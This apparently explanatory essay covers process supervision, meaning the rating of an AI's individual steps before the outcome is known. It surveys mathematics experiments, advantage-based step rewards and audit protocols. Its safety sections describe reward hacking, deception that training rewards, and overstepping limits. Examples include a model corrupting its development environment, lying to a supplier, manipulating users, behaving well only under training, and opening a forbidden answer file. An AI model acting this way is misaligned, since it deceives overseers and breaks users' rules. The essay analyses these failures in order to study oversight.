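# Judging an AI's Intermediate Steps Before the Outcome Is Known

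## Process supervision and the need to judge steps early

Process supervision is a way of training an AI system on ratings of its individual steps, such as the lines of a proof or the commands it issues on a computer. The usual alternative, outcome supervision, rates only the result of the whole task. Step ratings attract interest for two reasons. They give a model feedback on where it went wrong, which a single rating at the end does not, and some safety researchers think they remove an incentive for misconduct that comes from rewarding results. Both benefits depend on someone being able to tell a good step from a bad one before the task is over.

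### Steps, values and advantages

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. A *step* is a unit of work that someone rates on its own, such as a line of a proof, a call to a software tool, or a proposed experiment. The *outcome* is the result of the whole task, which nobody knows until all the steps are done. The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a rule that chooses the next step based on the problem and the steps so far. The *reward* is the number that training pushes the policy to increase.

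*Value* is the total reward the policy can expect from a given point in the task onward. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of a half-finished solution is simply the chance that the policy will finish it correctly. *Advantage* measures what a single step does to that chance. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, treat each line of a mathematical solution as a step and define its advantage as

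*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

where *s* is the problem plus the steps so far, *a* is the next step, *V*(*s*) is the value before that step and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value just after it. Suppose a model partway through a problem would go on to the right answer 50% of the time, and after one more line it would do so 60% of the time. That line has an advantage of 0.1. If the following line drops the chance to 55%, its advantage is −0.05, even though the model is still better placed than it was at the start.

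Researchers can estimate these numbers with *rollouts*, which are completions of the task from a chosen point. They might let the model finish the problem 100 times from just before the line and 100 times from just after it, then compare how many answers are correct. This evaluates a single step using only outcomes. A *rater*, a person who scores steps, usually has no such counts and has to judge the line by reading it. Many *step graders*, AI models that score steps in place of people, also have to judge it this way. Researchers call a step grader trained for this purpose a process reward model.

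Outcome supervision takes little effort wherever a program can check the answer, but it gives a long chain of work a single score. When a forty-line solution ends in a wrong answer, the score does not show which line failed, and training discourages the sound lines along with the faulty one. Step ratings locate the fault, but somebody has to produce them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists expensive labels as one drawback of process rewards, along with the risk that a grader which favours plausible-looking steps over valid ones will teach a policy to sound correct while it becomes less reliable.

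### Two experiments in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two methods on a task in ordinary language. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, and measured how often a model got the final answer wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step. The second kind of error is easy to miss. One model, asked how many face masks a man uses every two days, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the correct answer, 12.

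The team collected step ratings by asking people to mark the first major mistake in a solution, meaning a step that stated something incorrect or made the right solution unreachable unless the model undid it. The team also counted imitation of human worked solutions as process supervision, since it teaches every line and not just the answer. Several of its models used one of two reward models to pick the best of 96 attempts at each problem. One was trained on the human step ratings, and the other only on whether final answers were right.

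| Training and selection in Uesato and colleagues | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers only, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of worked solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, outcome-trained reward model picks | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, step-trained reward model picks | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the outcome-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
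| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The main result was a fall in reasoning errors among solutions with correct answers, from 14.0%, the previous best, to 3.4%. The model that reached 3.4% learned from a reward model trained on outcomes rather than on human step ratings. A model that did use human step ratings performed about as well, given how noisy the measurements were. The 3.4% could be anything from 0% to 6.8%, depending on whether one rater or both had to flag an error. The figures support the claim that training directly on final answers, with no worked solutions and no reward model, left many more reasoning errors in solutions with correct answers.

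Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome-trained reward model agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspected that the model found it easier to recognise sound steps than to work out the answer, so training it on outcomes had approximated process supervision. They warned that this might be specific to mathematics.

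Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI ran a larger test in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024, first released in 2023). They gathered about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to MATH, a harder set of problems. They trained a step grader on these labels and had it choose among up to 1,860 attempts at each of 500 held-out problems. The grader estimated the probability that each step was correct and picked the solution with the highest product of these probabilities. Its choices were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome-trained reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote.

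The two graders in that comparison had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller one in which only the kind of supervision varied. They used the large step grader in place of human raters, and step supervision again performed better. They didn't train the model that wrote the solutions in either test. Their results therefore show that step ratings produce a better judge of finished solutions, but not that training a model against those ratings makes it better at solving problems. In its announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), OpenAI presented the result as a rare case in which the safer method also performed better, and added that nobody knew how well it would generalize beyond mathematics.

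### Why mathematics was easy on the raters

In both experiments, raters knew the correct final answer. Uesato and colleagues showed them a reference solution next to the model's attempt. Lightman and colleagues gave them the final answer but withheld reference solutions, to avoid biasing them towards one route. Both teams also spent most of their labelling effort on problems the model tended to get wrong. In the main phase of the OpenAI project, only about 13% of the solutions that raters saw ended correctly, so their job was mostly to find the mistake in a solution they could tell was wrong.

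Rater agreement in the DeepMind study suggests how much this helped. On the training data, two raters picked the same first mistake 92% of the time. On the evaluation data, where every final answer was right, they agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning was free of error. Most of those solutions were sound, though, so two raters would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.915 on the training data and 0.34 on the evaluation data. The tasks differ, and the first figure is somewhat inflated because the team had already used the same data to drop its least consistent raters. Still, the team thought that a wrong answer usually comes with a clear mistake, while a faulty step behind a right answer can be subtle. These were grade-school problems, and the raters were the 21 of 91 candidates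 who had passed a qualifying test.

In mathematics, rewarding right answers goes some way towards rewarding right steps, because a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. Uesato and colleagues expected the two to diverge in other fields, and gave the example of an assistant that raises its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

Step ratings have since spread to such fields. *FaithMed* (2026) applies them to medical reasoning, scoring each search or answer against rubrics for how well a model gathers, appraises and applies evidence. Training still relies mainly on final results where a program can check them. For example, *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the correctness of the answer as the primary objective and adds step scores as a supplement. Many step graders have to judge early. The one in *Process Rewards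 with Learned Reliability* (2026) receives only the problem and the steps up to the current one, and estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct.

### The safety motive

Training on outcomes reinforces whatever behaviour led to a good result, including misconduct that nobody noticed. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, describes a model that writes code and also corrupts the development environment so that the code appears to work better than it does. If supervisors miss this, the higher score reinforces looking for tricks they will miss. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns high reward through behaviour its designers would reject if they understood it. Penalising the cases supervisors catch may not help much, because a model can learn to misbehave only where it expects to succeed. Such a model has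 a reason to play along with training, so its good conduct there is weak evidence of what it will do later. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), which both mathematics papers cite, argues that racing to train ever more powerful models on human feedback and performance metrics would probably end in an AI takeover.

Step ratings are meant to keep an action's later consequences from increasing its reward. If an assistant earns reward for its users' overall satisfaction, it can gain by nudging them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, Uesato and colleagues argue, a later shift in their preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it. They said this argument still needed testing, and their word problems gave a model nothing to tamper with. The argument also holds only if training does not credit earlier steps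 with the rewards for later ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the sum of present and future rewards, so it can still reinforce an early step for the later rewards it makes possible. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) found this in *MONA* when they trained models that way on step-level rewards.

### Auditing a proposal before anyone acts on it

Karnofsky's remedy was to reward an AI for producing a plan that makes sense to the people who read it, and to leave out of the score how well the plan works. The sketch is short. Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, worked out a fuller version after a long exchange in which, by Byrnes's own account, he had at first misunderstood the idea. Training in this reconstruction goes roughly as follows:

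1. The AI works inside a closed environment. It can think for hours, keep notes and read a stored copy of the internet, but it cannot send anything out or talk to people.
2. When it needs something from the outside world, it proposes a step. This can be a suggestion for humans to carry out, or an action that a simple script could execute at once, such as sending a particular email.
3. The developers freeze a small fraction of these proposals before execution. Auditors examine each frozen proposal carefully, perhaps next to alternatives from repeated runs of the same stretch of thinking, and score how reasonable it looks.
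4. The developers update the model on that score and on nothing else. The update touches only the work the AI has done since it completed its previous step, and treats everything earlier as fixed.

Proposals outside the sample go ahead without an audit, so the AI can still get things done in the world.

Most of the safety argument depends on the fourth point. An AI asked to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distance, might propose an email that exaggerates the size of a coming order, leading the supplier to cut its price. Rewarding the AI for cheaper sensors would reinforce the lie. Under the audit protocol, the price cut doesn't affect training, because the only score the email can receive is the one auditors give it before it is sent. The auditors may well miss the lie and approve the email. Training would then reward a bad proposal, but it would not reward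 the AI for finding out that lying to suppliers works.

Byrnes accepts that the protocol deals with the case in which an AI takes small, unnoticed steps towards more money or influence, does better at its task as a result, and grows bolder as training reinforces those steps. In Byrnes's view, it does not address an AI that behaves well throughout training and turns on its developers afterwards. Byrnes also grants that the protocol trains the AI to make proposals look better than they are, and doubts that an AI trained this way could accomplish much.

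An earlier proposal with almost the same name, *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022), seeks safety in a different way, by building AI systems out of parts that people understand. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun wrote it for the research organisation Ought. Their example is a review of the scientific literature on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The system clarifies the question, searches for papers, checks each study for relevance and risk of bias, discards the weak ones and combines the rest. Each part has a job that makes sense by itself, and people can demonstrate or rate that job without waiting to see whether the final advice was good. Stuhlmüller and Byun note that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

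Stuhlmüller and Byun also had a practical reason for supervising process, largely unrelated to misconduct. The outcomes of decades-long forecasts, policy decisions and much research arrive too late or cost too much to train on. They saw the central difficulty as breaking such long tasks into short ones that are meaningful on their own.

Karnofsky's version, as Byrnes reconstructs it, does not require this decomposition. The AI may think for five hours in ways no human can follow, provided it stays in its closed environment and the auditors judge its output. This makes the rater's job harder, because assessing a proposal that rests on five hours of unseen work is a much larger task than checking whether a study was a randomised trial, which is a small question with a definite answer.

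Neither version gives the rater an answer key like the one in the mathematics experiments. If the rater approves good and bad proposals equally often, training does not favor the good ones. A rater who is swayed by confident wording trains the policy to write confidently. Later results cannot correct these errors because they are deliberately excluded from the score. Process supervision therefore requires a rater who can tell good steps from bad ones without knowing the result.

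## What a step rating measures: validity, progress or permission

A rater who calls a step good may mean that it is correct, that it helps, or that the rules allow it. *Validity* is whether a step is correct, given what came before. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) defines a reasoning step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. *Progress* is whether the step raises the chance that the task succeeds. *Permission* is whether the step follows the rules that developers or users have set, such as which files an assistant may open.

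A rater can in principle decide whether a step is valid and permitted from the step, the work so far and the rules, but judging progress before the outcome is known requires a forecast. Applying some rules also requires a forecast, such as "do nothing that could lose customer data", but applying a rule about which files to open does not.

Published definitions often conflate validity and progress. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a process reward model as estimating whether a step is "useful or correct". *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, the manual for a labelling program, defines a correct step as one that helped and an incorrect step as one that hurt. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes the two. It notes that some researchers use "process reward model" for models that estimate the chance of eventually reaching a right answer, but it defines the term by step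 correctness instead.

### One equation, four possible steps

Suppose a weak model has to find every real solution of *x*³ = 4*x*. The answer is −2, 0 and 2. The model reaches this answer in 4 of 8 rollouts from its current position. The table gives four lines it might write next. Eight rollouts are far too few to tell a real change from luck, so we treat the fractions as exact success rates.

| Next step | Success afterwards | Validity | Progress | Permission |
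|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem: "We need every real *x* with *x*³ = 4*x*" | 4 in 8 | Valid | 0 | Allowed |
| Takes a shortcut: "Dividing by *x* gives *x*² = 4" | 6 in 8 | Invalid | +0.25 | Allowed |
| Proves a lemma: "The curve *y* = *x*³ − 4*x* turns at *x* = ±2/√3" | 2 in 8 | Valid | −0.25 | Allowed |
| Opens an answer file that the user put off limits, and copies it correctly | 8 in 8 | Valid | +0.5 | Forbidden |

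The division is invalid because it assumes that *x* is not zero, which loses a solution. But it quickly gets the model to an easy equation, and in six of the eight rollouts the model later tries *x* = 0 and recovers the missing solution. The lemma about turning points is true, but it leads the model into curve sketching, and in most rollouts the model never returns to the question. If only progress were rewarded, opening the answer file would score highest. Rewarding only validity would give the restatement and the lemma the same score, and rewarding only permission would give the same score to all of the first three rows.

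The later repair does not make the shortcut valid. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* labels the whole solution up to a given point, on the grounds that steps after an error inherit it and have no clear correctness of their own. Under that convention, the six repaired solutions stay marked as erroneous to the end, even though they reach the right answer.

Progress, unlike validity, depends on which model finishes the work. A model that never checks for lost solutions would fail every time after dividing by *x*, so the same line would lower its chances instead of raising them, even though the line is equally invalid for both models.

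Cases like the repaired shortcut are common on hard problems. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) cites a benchmark in which invalid reasoning with a correct answer reached 51.8% on a set of olympiad problems. The link between right steps and right answers is much weaker on these problems than in grade-school arithmetic, where it helped raters.

### Steps that are hard to place

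An exploratory step, such as "let's try some small values of *n*", makes almost no claim that could be valid or invalid. A rater can check the arithmetic that follows, but can judge the decision to try small values only by how likely it is to help. Steps that gather information are similar. A search query is neither true nor false, and its value depends on what it might return and whether the model could use that.

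Advantage can give a step credit for gathering information, provided the rater averages over the step's possible results. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of fixing a software fault without reading a log. If it reads the log, half the time the log shows the faulty part, and the chance rises to 90%. The other half of the time the log is empty, which rules out the easiest explanation and lowers the chance to 40%. The average is 65%, so reading the log has an advantage of 0.15, even though it lowers the chance half the time. A rater who marks the step down because the log turned out to be empty is scoring luck as well as the decision.

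A dead end can be worth trying for the same reason. An approach that works three times in ten and takes little effort when it fails may be the best next step, although it will usually contribute nothing to the final solution. So it matters where one step ends and the next begins. Trying induction may deserve a good rating, while continuing with it two pages after it has clearly failed may deserve a bad one.

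Permission differs most clearly from validity and progress when a forbidden action looks harmless. Suppose an AI support agent is told to contact customers only through the ticket system, but it sends a customer a short, polite and accurate email, and the customer replies sooner. A rater checking for mistakes or usefulness would approve the email, because it contains no errors and makes the case more likely to be solved. Only a rater who knows the rule can object. Waiting for the outcome would not expose the violation, because the case turns out well.

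### Which tasks have steps with checkable validity

People can check a step's validity when the step makes a claim and there is an accepted procedure for testing that kind of claim. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) lists checking arithmetic in mathematics problems, checking constraints in symbolic puzzles, checking proofs in formal languages, and replaying an agent's tool calls. A proof checker can determine whether a line follows, but not whether the line is useful. Replaying a tool call can confirm that the tool returns what the agent reported, but not that the agent had any reason to use that tool. This is a large part of why agents' tool calls are hard to label.

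Even in plain factual reasoning, a rater needs to know what to check a step against. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* gives the example of a step that says Einstein died in 1965. If the question gives the year of death as 1955, the step contradicts its source, which the survey calls a failure of groundedness. If the question gives only a birth year of 1879 and an age at death of 76, the inference is wrong, and the survey calls the step invalid. Both are failures of validity in the broad sense used here. The survey treats usefulness separately and reports that earlier studies repeatedly found steps that were valid but not useful, and steps that were useful but not valid.

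Planning puzzles are a rare case in which a program can measure both validity and progress. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) generated about a million labelled steps from 14,714 such puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse. Their program first checks whether the current position allows the move. If it does, a planner searches ahead from the resulting position.

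| Kind of move | Reward | What the program has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| The rules of the puzzle do not allow it | 0 | The current position |
| Leaves the goal out of reach | 0.25 | All possible futures |
| Forces the best plan to return to an earlier position | 0.5 | The best plan from there |
| Legal, but on no best plan | 0.75 | The best plan from there |
| On at least one best plan | 1 | The best plan from there |

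In Sokoban, pushing a box into the wrong corner is legal but can make the puzzle unsolvable, and checking the move's legality would not reveal this. Rating validity and progress on a single scale also requires deciding which matters more. The scale places an illegal move below a legal move that makes the puzzle unsolvable. If the illegal move fails and leaves the puzzle unchanged, a measure of progress alone would rank it higher.

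Pisano and Navigli could run the search because they kept the puzzles short, with best plans averaging about eight moves. Nobody has a planner of this kind for a research project or a business negotiation. Many steps in such work are choices, such as which paper to read or which experiment to run, and a choice can be sensible or permitted without being valid in any sense a checker could test. Process supervision therefore relies more on forecasts of progress in these fields than in mathematics.

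### What OpenAI asked its labellers

Step ratings in PRM800K, OpenAI's large human-labelled mathematics dataset, cover both validity and progress. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and contained only computations they could verify easily. Labellers marked it positive if it met all those conditions and also moved towards the solution. They marked every other step negative.

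Labellers judged progress when choosing between neutral and positive, and mostly validity when choosing between negative and neutral, though a step could be marked bad for other reasons too. Under the full instructions for the main phase of labelling, they had about 30 seconds to verify a step and were to mark it bad if they needed pencil and paper, even if it was true, or if it led into an immediately obvious dead end. A sensible attempt in a direction that later proved wrong could still get the top rating, because OpenAI wanted models to learn to recover from such attempts. The ratings did not cover permission, since a written solution to a textbook problem has few rules to break.

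In one example from the instructions, the rating changes even though every step is valid. The problem is to find the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the solution works through the powers of 2 one at a time. The first few lines deserve the top rating. Somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰ the labeller should drop to the middle rating, because by then the solver ought to have noticed that the last digits repeat, and further lines are correct but no longer help.

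Under these rules, the restatement of *x*³ = 4*x* would be neutral and the division by *x* negative. In the main phase, labelling ended at the first negative step, so the labeller would never have reached the repair. The lemma about turning points is harder to classify. It is true and easy to verify, so a labeller who did not foresee the detour might well mark it positive.

Lightman and colleagues kept the neutral label partly so they could decide later how to treat ambiguous steps. When they used the grader, they could count neutral steps as positive, which gives something close to a validity score, or as negative, which also requires progress. The first phase of their data collection suggests that this choice matters. In that phase, labellers rated several alternatives for each step, and the solution continued from a positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions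 got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made almost no progress.

### Measuring progress with a second model

Setlur and colleagues argued that step rewards should measure progress and not mainly correctness, because a model may have to write trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on the way to finding an answer. They wanted to reward the change a step makes in the chance of success, since the chance itself also depends on the position the step started from. A search that keeps only the partial solutions with the highest chance of success can keep a step that lowers that chance by 0.05 from a strong position and discard one that raises it by 0.20 from a weak position.

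The obvious way to measure the change is with rollouts from the model in training. This adds nothing to training on outcomes, since standard reinforcement learning methods already compute that advantage from the final results, and adding it again leaves the direction of learning unchanged. It is also uninformative for a model that nearly always fails, because its chance of success is close to zero both before and after almost any step. Setlur and colleagues therefore used a separate *prover*, a second policy that completes the solution from before and after the step. The effective reward for a step *a* taken at position *s* is

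*Q*π(*s*, *a*) + α*A*μ(*s*, *a*)

where π is the model in training, μ is the prover, and α sets how much the prover's view counts. The first term is the model's own chance of success after the step, and the second is the change in the prover's chance.

A very strong prover does badly in this role, because it can solve the problem from almost anywhere. One convenient family of provers takes *K* attempts from the model and keeps the best. If the model succeeds with probability *p* and the selection is perfect, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. For a step that raises the model's own chance from 10% to 20%, the formula gives:

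| Prover | Before the step | After the step | Measured progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The best-of-4 prover clearly distinguishes the step from the alternatives, while the best-of-32 prover barely does. Setlur and colleagues proved, in an idealised setting, that the guaranteed improvement is larger when the prover separates the model's possible steps more sharply, and smaller when it ranks those steps very differently from the model's own advantages. A prover can therefore be weaker than the model it helps. In their search experiments, a model with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was a better prover for a 27-billion-parameter model than the larger model itself.

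They tested the method on MATH with Google's Gemma models. Searching with a grader trained to predict the prover's progress was over 8% more accurate than picking among complete solutions with an outcome-trained grader. Adding the progress reward to reinforcement learning raised accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone and reduced the training data needed to about a sixth. The models were small and the work dates from 2024, but it was early evidence that step rewards could improve the model that writes the solutions as well as the choice among them.

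In the same work, when Setlur and colleagues rewarded steps by a strong prover's raw chance of success, the trained model learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover can still solve the problem after a rephrasing, so the rephrasing scored high without making progress. An advantage reward, which measures how much a step changes the prover's chance of success, would have given the rephrasing about zero.

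### Why advantages are sound and raw returns can mislead

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantage under any fixed policy is a sound step reward, meaning that a policy that maximises the total advantage also maximises the original reward. For example, when each step has only one possible result and the only reward comes at the end, each advantage is the value after a step minus the value before it. When these advantages are added up along a solution, the intermediate values cancel and leave the final result minus the starting value, and the starting value is the same for every solution. Raw expected returns do not cancel, so a policy can be rewarded several times for the same promising position.

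The counterexample has two steps. Going left at the first step leads to a choice between rewards of 1 and 0, and going right leads to a choice between 2/3 and 1/2. The reference policy, whose expected returns serve as ratings, goes left and always picks the lower reward at the second step. The table covers the case where the policy in training picks the higher one.

| First move | True reward | Sum of expected returns | Sum of advantages |
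|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

Training on expected returns sends the policy right, and it loses a third of the available reward. Training on advantages sends it left.

However, the guarantee applies to the sum. On the first move alone, going right has an advantage of 1/2 and going left has none, because the reference policy would waste the better position it leads to. A policy that learned only from the rating of its current step would therefore go right. This matters for the safety proposals because the audit protocol that Byrnes reconstructed trains each step only on its own score. In such a scheme, raters have to assume that later steps will be done competently, or revise their ratings as the policy improves. The proof also requires advantage estimates that are accurate on average across the situations a policy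 might reach, which in practice takes many rollouts and a reliable way to check answers.

Jia and colleagues also asked whether step labels are necessary in the first place. Their main theorem concerns a learner that has a stock of completed tasks and only the total reward for each. The learner looks for a step-by-step reward function whose sums match the recorded totals, and then uses that function to fill in the missing step labels. The error in estimating how well a new policy would do is at most of the order of

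*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* log(|*R*|/δ) / *n*)

where *H* is the number of steps, *n* the number of recorded tasks, |*R*| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the accepted chance of failure. *C* is a measure of coverage: the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some step in some situation and how often the policy that produced the data did. Learning from outcomes is then statistically no harder than learning from step labels, up to polynomial factors in the length of the task. The theorem assumes that:

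- the data already exist, and a single fixed policy produced them;
- the data cover the situations and steps that the new policy will reach;
- the true step rewards are among the candidates;
- the recorded outcome is the sum of the step rewards.

Even polynomial growth can require far more data. To keep the bound constant, *n* has to grow with the cube of *H*, so a task ten times as long needs a thousand times as many examples. The coverage assumption is a bigger obstacle for language models. If a situation consists of the whole text so far, as in Setlur and colleagues' setup, covering every situation means covering every complete solution. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this equivalence when discussing a related training method. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each of 20 particular steps, *C* is already about a million. Jia and colleagues' theorem is a good reason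 to doubt that step labels have an inherent statistical advantage, but it gives little reason to expect outcome labels to suffice for long pieces of text.

The near-equivalence also has exceptions when the learner gathers its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar positive result for that setting, again under a coverage condition. But it also constructs a family of two-step problems in which the number of examples a learner needs grows roughly with the square of the problem's dimension if it sees step rewards, and exponentially if it sees only outcomes.

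All of these results are about how quickly a learner can maximise the outcome. They do not cover a rater who values validity or permission for its own sake. If opening the forbidden answer file does not lower the recorded totals, a reward function that fits those totals perfectly will not penalise it, however many examples the learner has.

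## Human step ratings as predictions of the outcome

If judging progress early takes a forecast, then many human step ratings may be outcome ratings in disguise, given in advance and partly by guesswork. The argument for this view goes:

1. Most steps in open-ended work have no merit apart from what they lead to.
2. A rater who scores such a step must therefore ask what it will lead to.
3. The rating is therefore a forecast of the outcome, and no better than the rater's forecasting.

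If human step ratings are predictions of the outcome, raters in process supervision still judge outcomes, but expected ones rather than observed ones. Raters give a *foresight rating* based on what they expect a step to lead to, and a *hindsight rating* after seeing its real or simulated consequences.

### Steps that are good or bad in themselves

Proofs are the clearest counterexample to the first premise. A mathematician can reject dividing both sides of *x*³ = 4*x* by *x* without knowing whether a later line will correct the mistake.

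Judging whether an agent follows rules is another counterexample. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators independently labelled the actions of computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a computer through its ordinary interface, as aligned or as one of three types of misaligned action. Across 2,264 actions, their agreement was 0.84 on Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. This high agreement suggests that people can often tell whether an action is on task without working out how the task will end. An experienced annotator had already removed uninformative steps, such as clicks on empty parts of the screen, so the raters may have been spared some hard cases. They could also have agreed on labels that were wrong.

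A rater can apply a rule or standard of proof without predicting what following it will lead to. This holds even if, as a defender of the premise could argue, rules and standards matter only because of their consequences, since whoever wrote the rule has already made that forecast.

The premise is much more plausible for choices such as which paper to read or which file to open first. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), an AI judge scored the actions of an agent that had to heat a mug. When the judge could see only the immediate result of each action, it gave opening the microwave a score of 0.18. The score rose to 0.66 when the judge could also see the agent heat the mug, and to 0.76 when it could see the whole run. Opening a microwave achieves nothing by itself, but anyone who knows how people heat mugs could have seen its purpose at the time, so the first score looks like a bad forecast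 of something predictable.

The word "most" in the premise is a guess, and the share of such steps surely varies between kinds of work.

### Ways around the forecast

Some rating schemes explicitly include a forecast. The prompt for an AI grader in *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning* (2025) includes a rating called "Odds of Success" and another for how much a step contributes to the final task. If a task takes five steps and all are correct, each contributes 1/5. A wrong step taken when four more are needed contributes −1/4. A human rater would have the same difficulty with this scale as the AI grader, because nobody knows how many steps remain until someone has found a way to complete the task.

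In other schemes, raters answer a narrower question. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), annotators judged recorded runs of computer-use agents against subgoals, which are milestones that a person can check separately. For each step, they recorded what the agent targeted, feasibly attempted, advanced and completed. Judging whether a step advanced the next milestone takes far less foresight than judging whether it made the whole task more likely to succeed. But somebody still had to predict that reaching the subgoals would lead to the goal. That prediction is easy when the route is well known, but harder in research, where finding the route is often most of the work.

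Raters can also judge steps after seeing what happened. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators of coding agents had the reference solution, access to the environment where the code ran, and all 15 recorded attempts at each task. They labelled a step as trial and error if the agent later reversed or replaced it, and they traced each failure back to the earliest decision that caused it. The second premise does not apply to these ratings because they were made in hindsight. But when a step grader trained on such labels scores a step in an unfinished run, it must predict whether the agent will later undo that step.

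Much skilled judgment is habit, but a rating given out of habit can still work as a forecast. A chess teacher may mark down an early queen move without calculating its consequences. That habit is worth having only because early queen moves have tended to turn out badly, so the teacher's rating is in effect a prediction based on past games. It will be wrong in positions where the usual pattern fails, and a new kind of task may have many such exceptions.

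Some ratings may not be forecasts even in this indirect sense. *Deep Research Comparator* (2025) describes a platform on which people vote on the intermediate steps of AI research agents and compare the agents' final reports. The agent that ranked highest on its reports received the lowest rate of upvotes for its steps. The platform's developers attribute this to the way that agent displayed its work, in loosely ordered and often very brief messages. Another agent showed its thoughts and actions in detail and got more upvotes. The upvotes were either poor forecasts or reactions to the display, in which case they contained even less information about the quality of the steps. This evidence is weak, because the comparison covered only three agents and a small number of queries.

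### Two models of what a preference means

The most direct evidence on whether people predict the outcome when they rate steps comes from research on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a common version, people compare two *segments* (short runs of consecutive steps) and say which they prefer. An algorithm then looks for a reward function that would explain their choices. This requires an assumption about how people choose, called a preference model.

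The usual assumption is that people compare *partial return*, the sum of the rewards collected within each segment. If these sums are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the probability that a person prefers the first segment is

*P*(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*R*₁ − *R*₂)))

If the sums are equal, each segment has a 50% chance of being chosen, and a larger gap makes the choice more certain. This model does not include a forecast, because nothing after the end of a segment counts.

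Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead compare *regret*, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. When each action has only one possible result,

regret = *V*(start) − (*R* + *V*(end))

Here *V* is the value under the best possible policy. Regret is therefore the best total available at the start of the segment, minus what the segment collected and the best total still available at its end. The rule for choosing has the same form as before, except that the segment with less regret now wins:

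*P*(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(regret₂ − regret₁)))

Suppose an agent on a grid is four moves from its goal and gets a reward of −1 for each move. One segment takes it two moves closer to the goal, and the other takes it two moves farther away.

| Segment | Value at start | Rewards collected | Value at end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves towards the goal | −4 | −2 | −2 | −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0 |
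| Two moves away from it | −4 | −2 | −6 | −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4 |

Both segments have a total reward of −2, so under the partial-return model people would choose between them at random. Under the regret model they would prefer the first with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%. This difference comes entirely from the value at the end, which is a prediction about moves that neither segment shows.

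Knox and colleagues give a second example with two cars. One is speeding towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet. The other scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. Partial return favours the first car, because only the second has lost anything so far.

When results depend partly on luck, regret measures the quality of the decision, excluding luck. The regret of a single action is then *V*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*), the negative of its advantage under the best policy. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is still a bad decision even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either the decision or the result, depending on their training and how they are asked.

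Knox and colleagues also showed that judgments of decisions can carry information that judgments of results lack. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a gamble gives either *w* or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if *w* is 11 and −0.5 if *w* is 9, so it is the better choice only in the first case. Somebody who compares results without error ranks winning first, playing safe second and losing third in both cases, so you can't tell from the ranking whether to gamble. Somebody who compares decisions prefers the gamble in the first case and the safe action in the second. More generally, they proved that unlimited regret-based preferences are enough to identify the best policies, while partial-return preferences sometimes are not.

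### The delivery game

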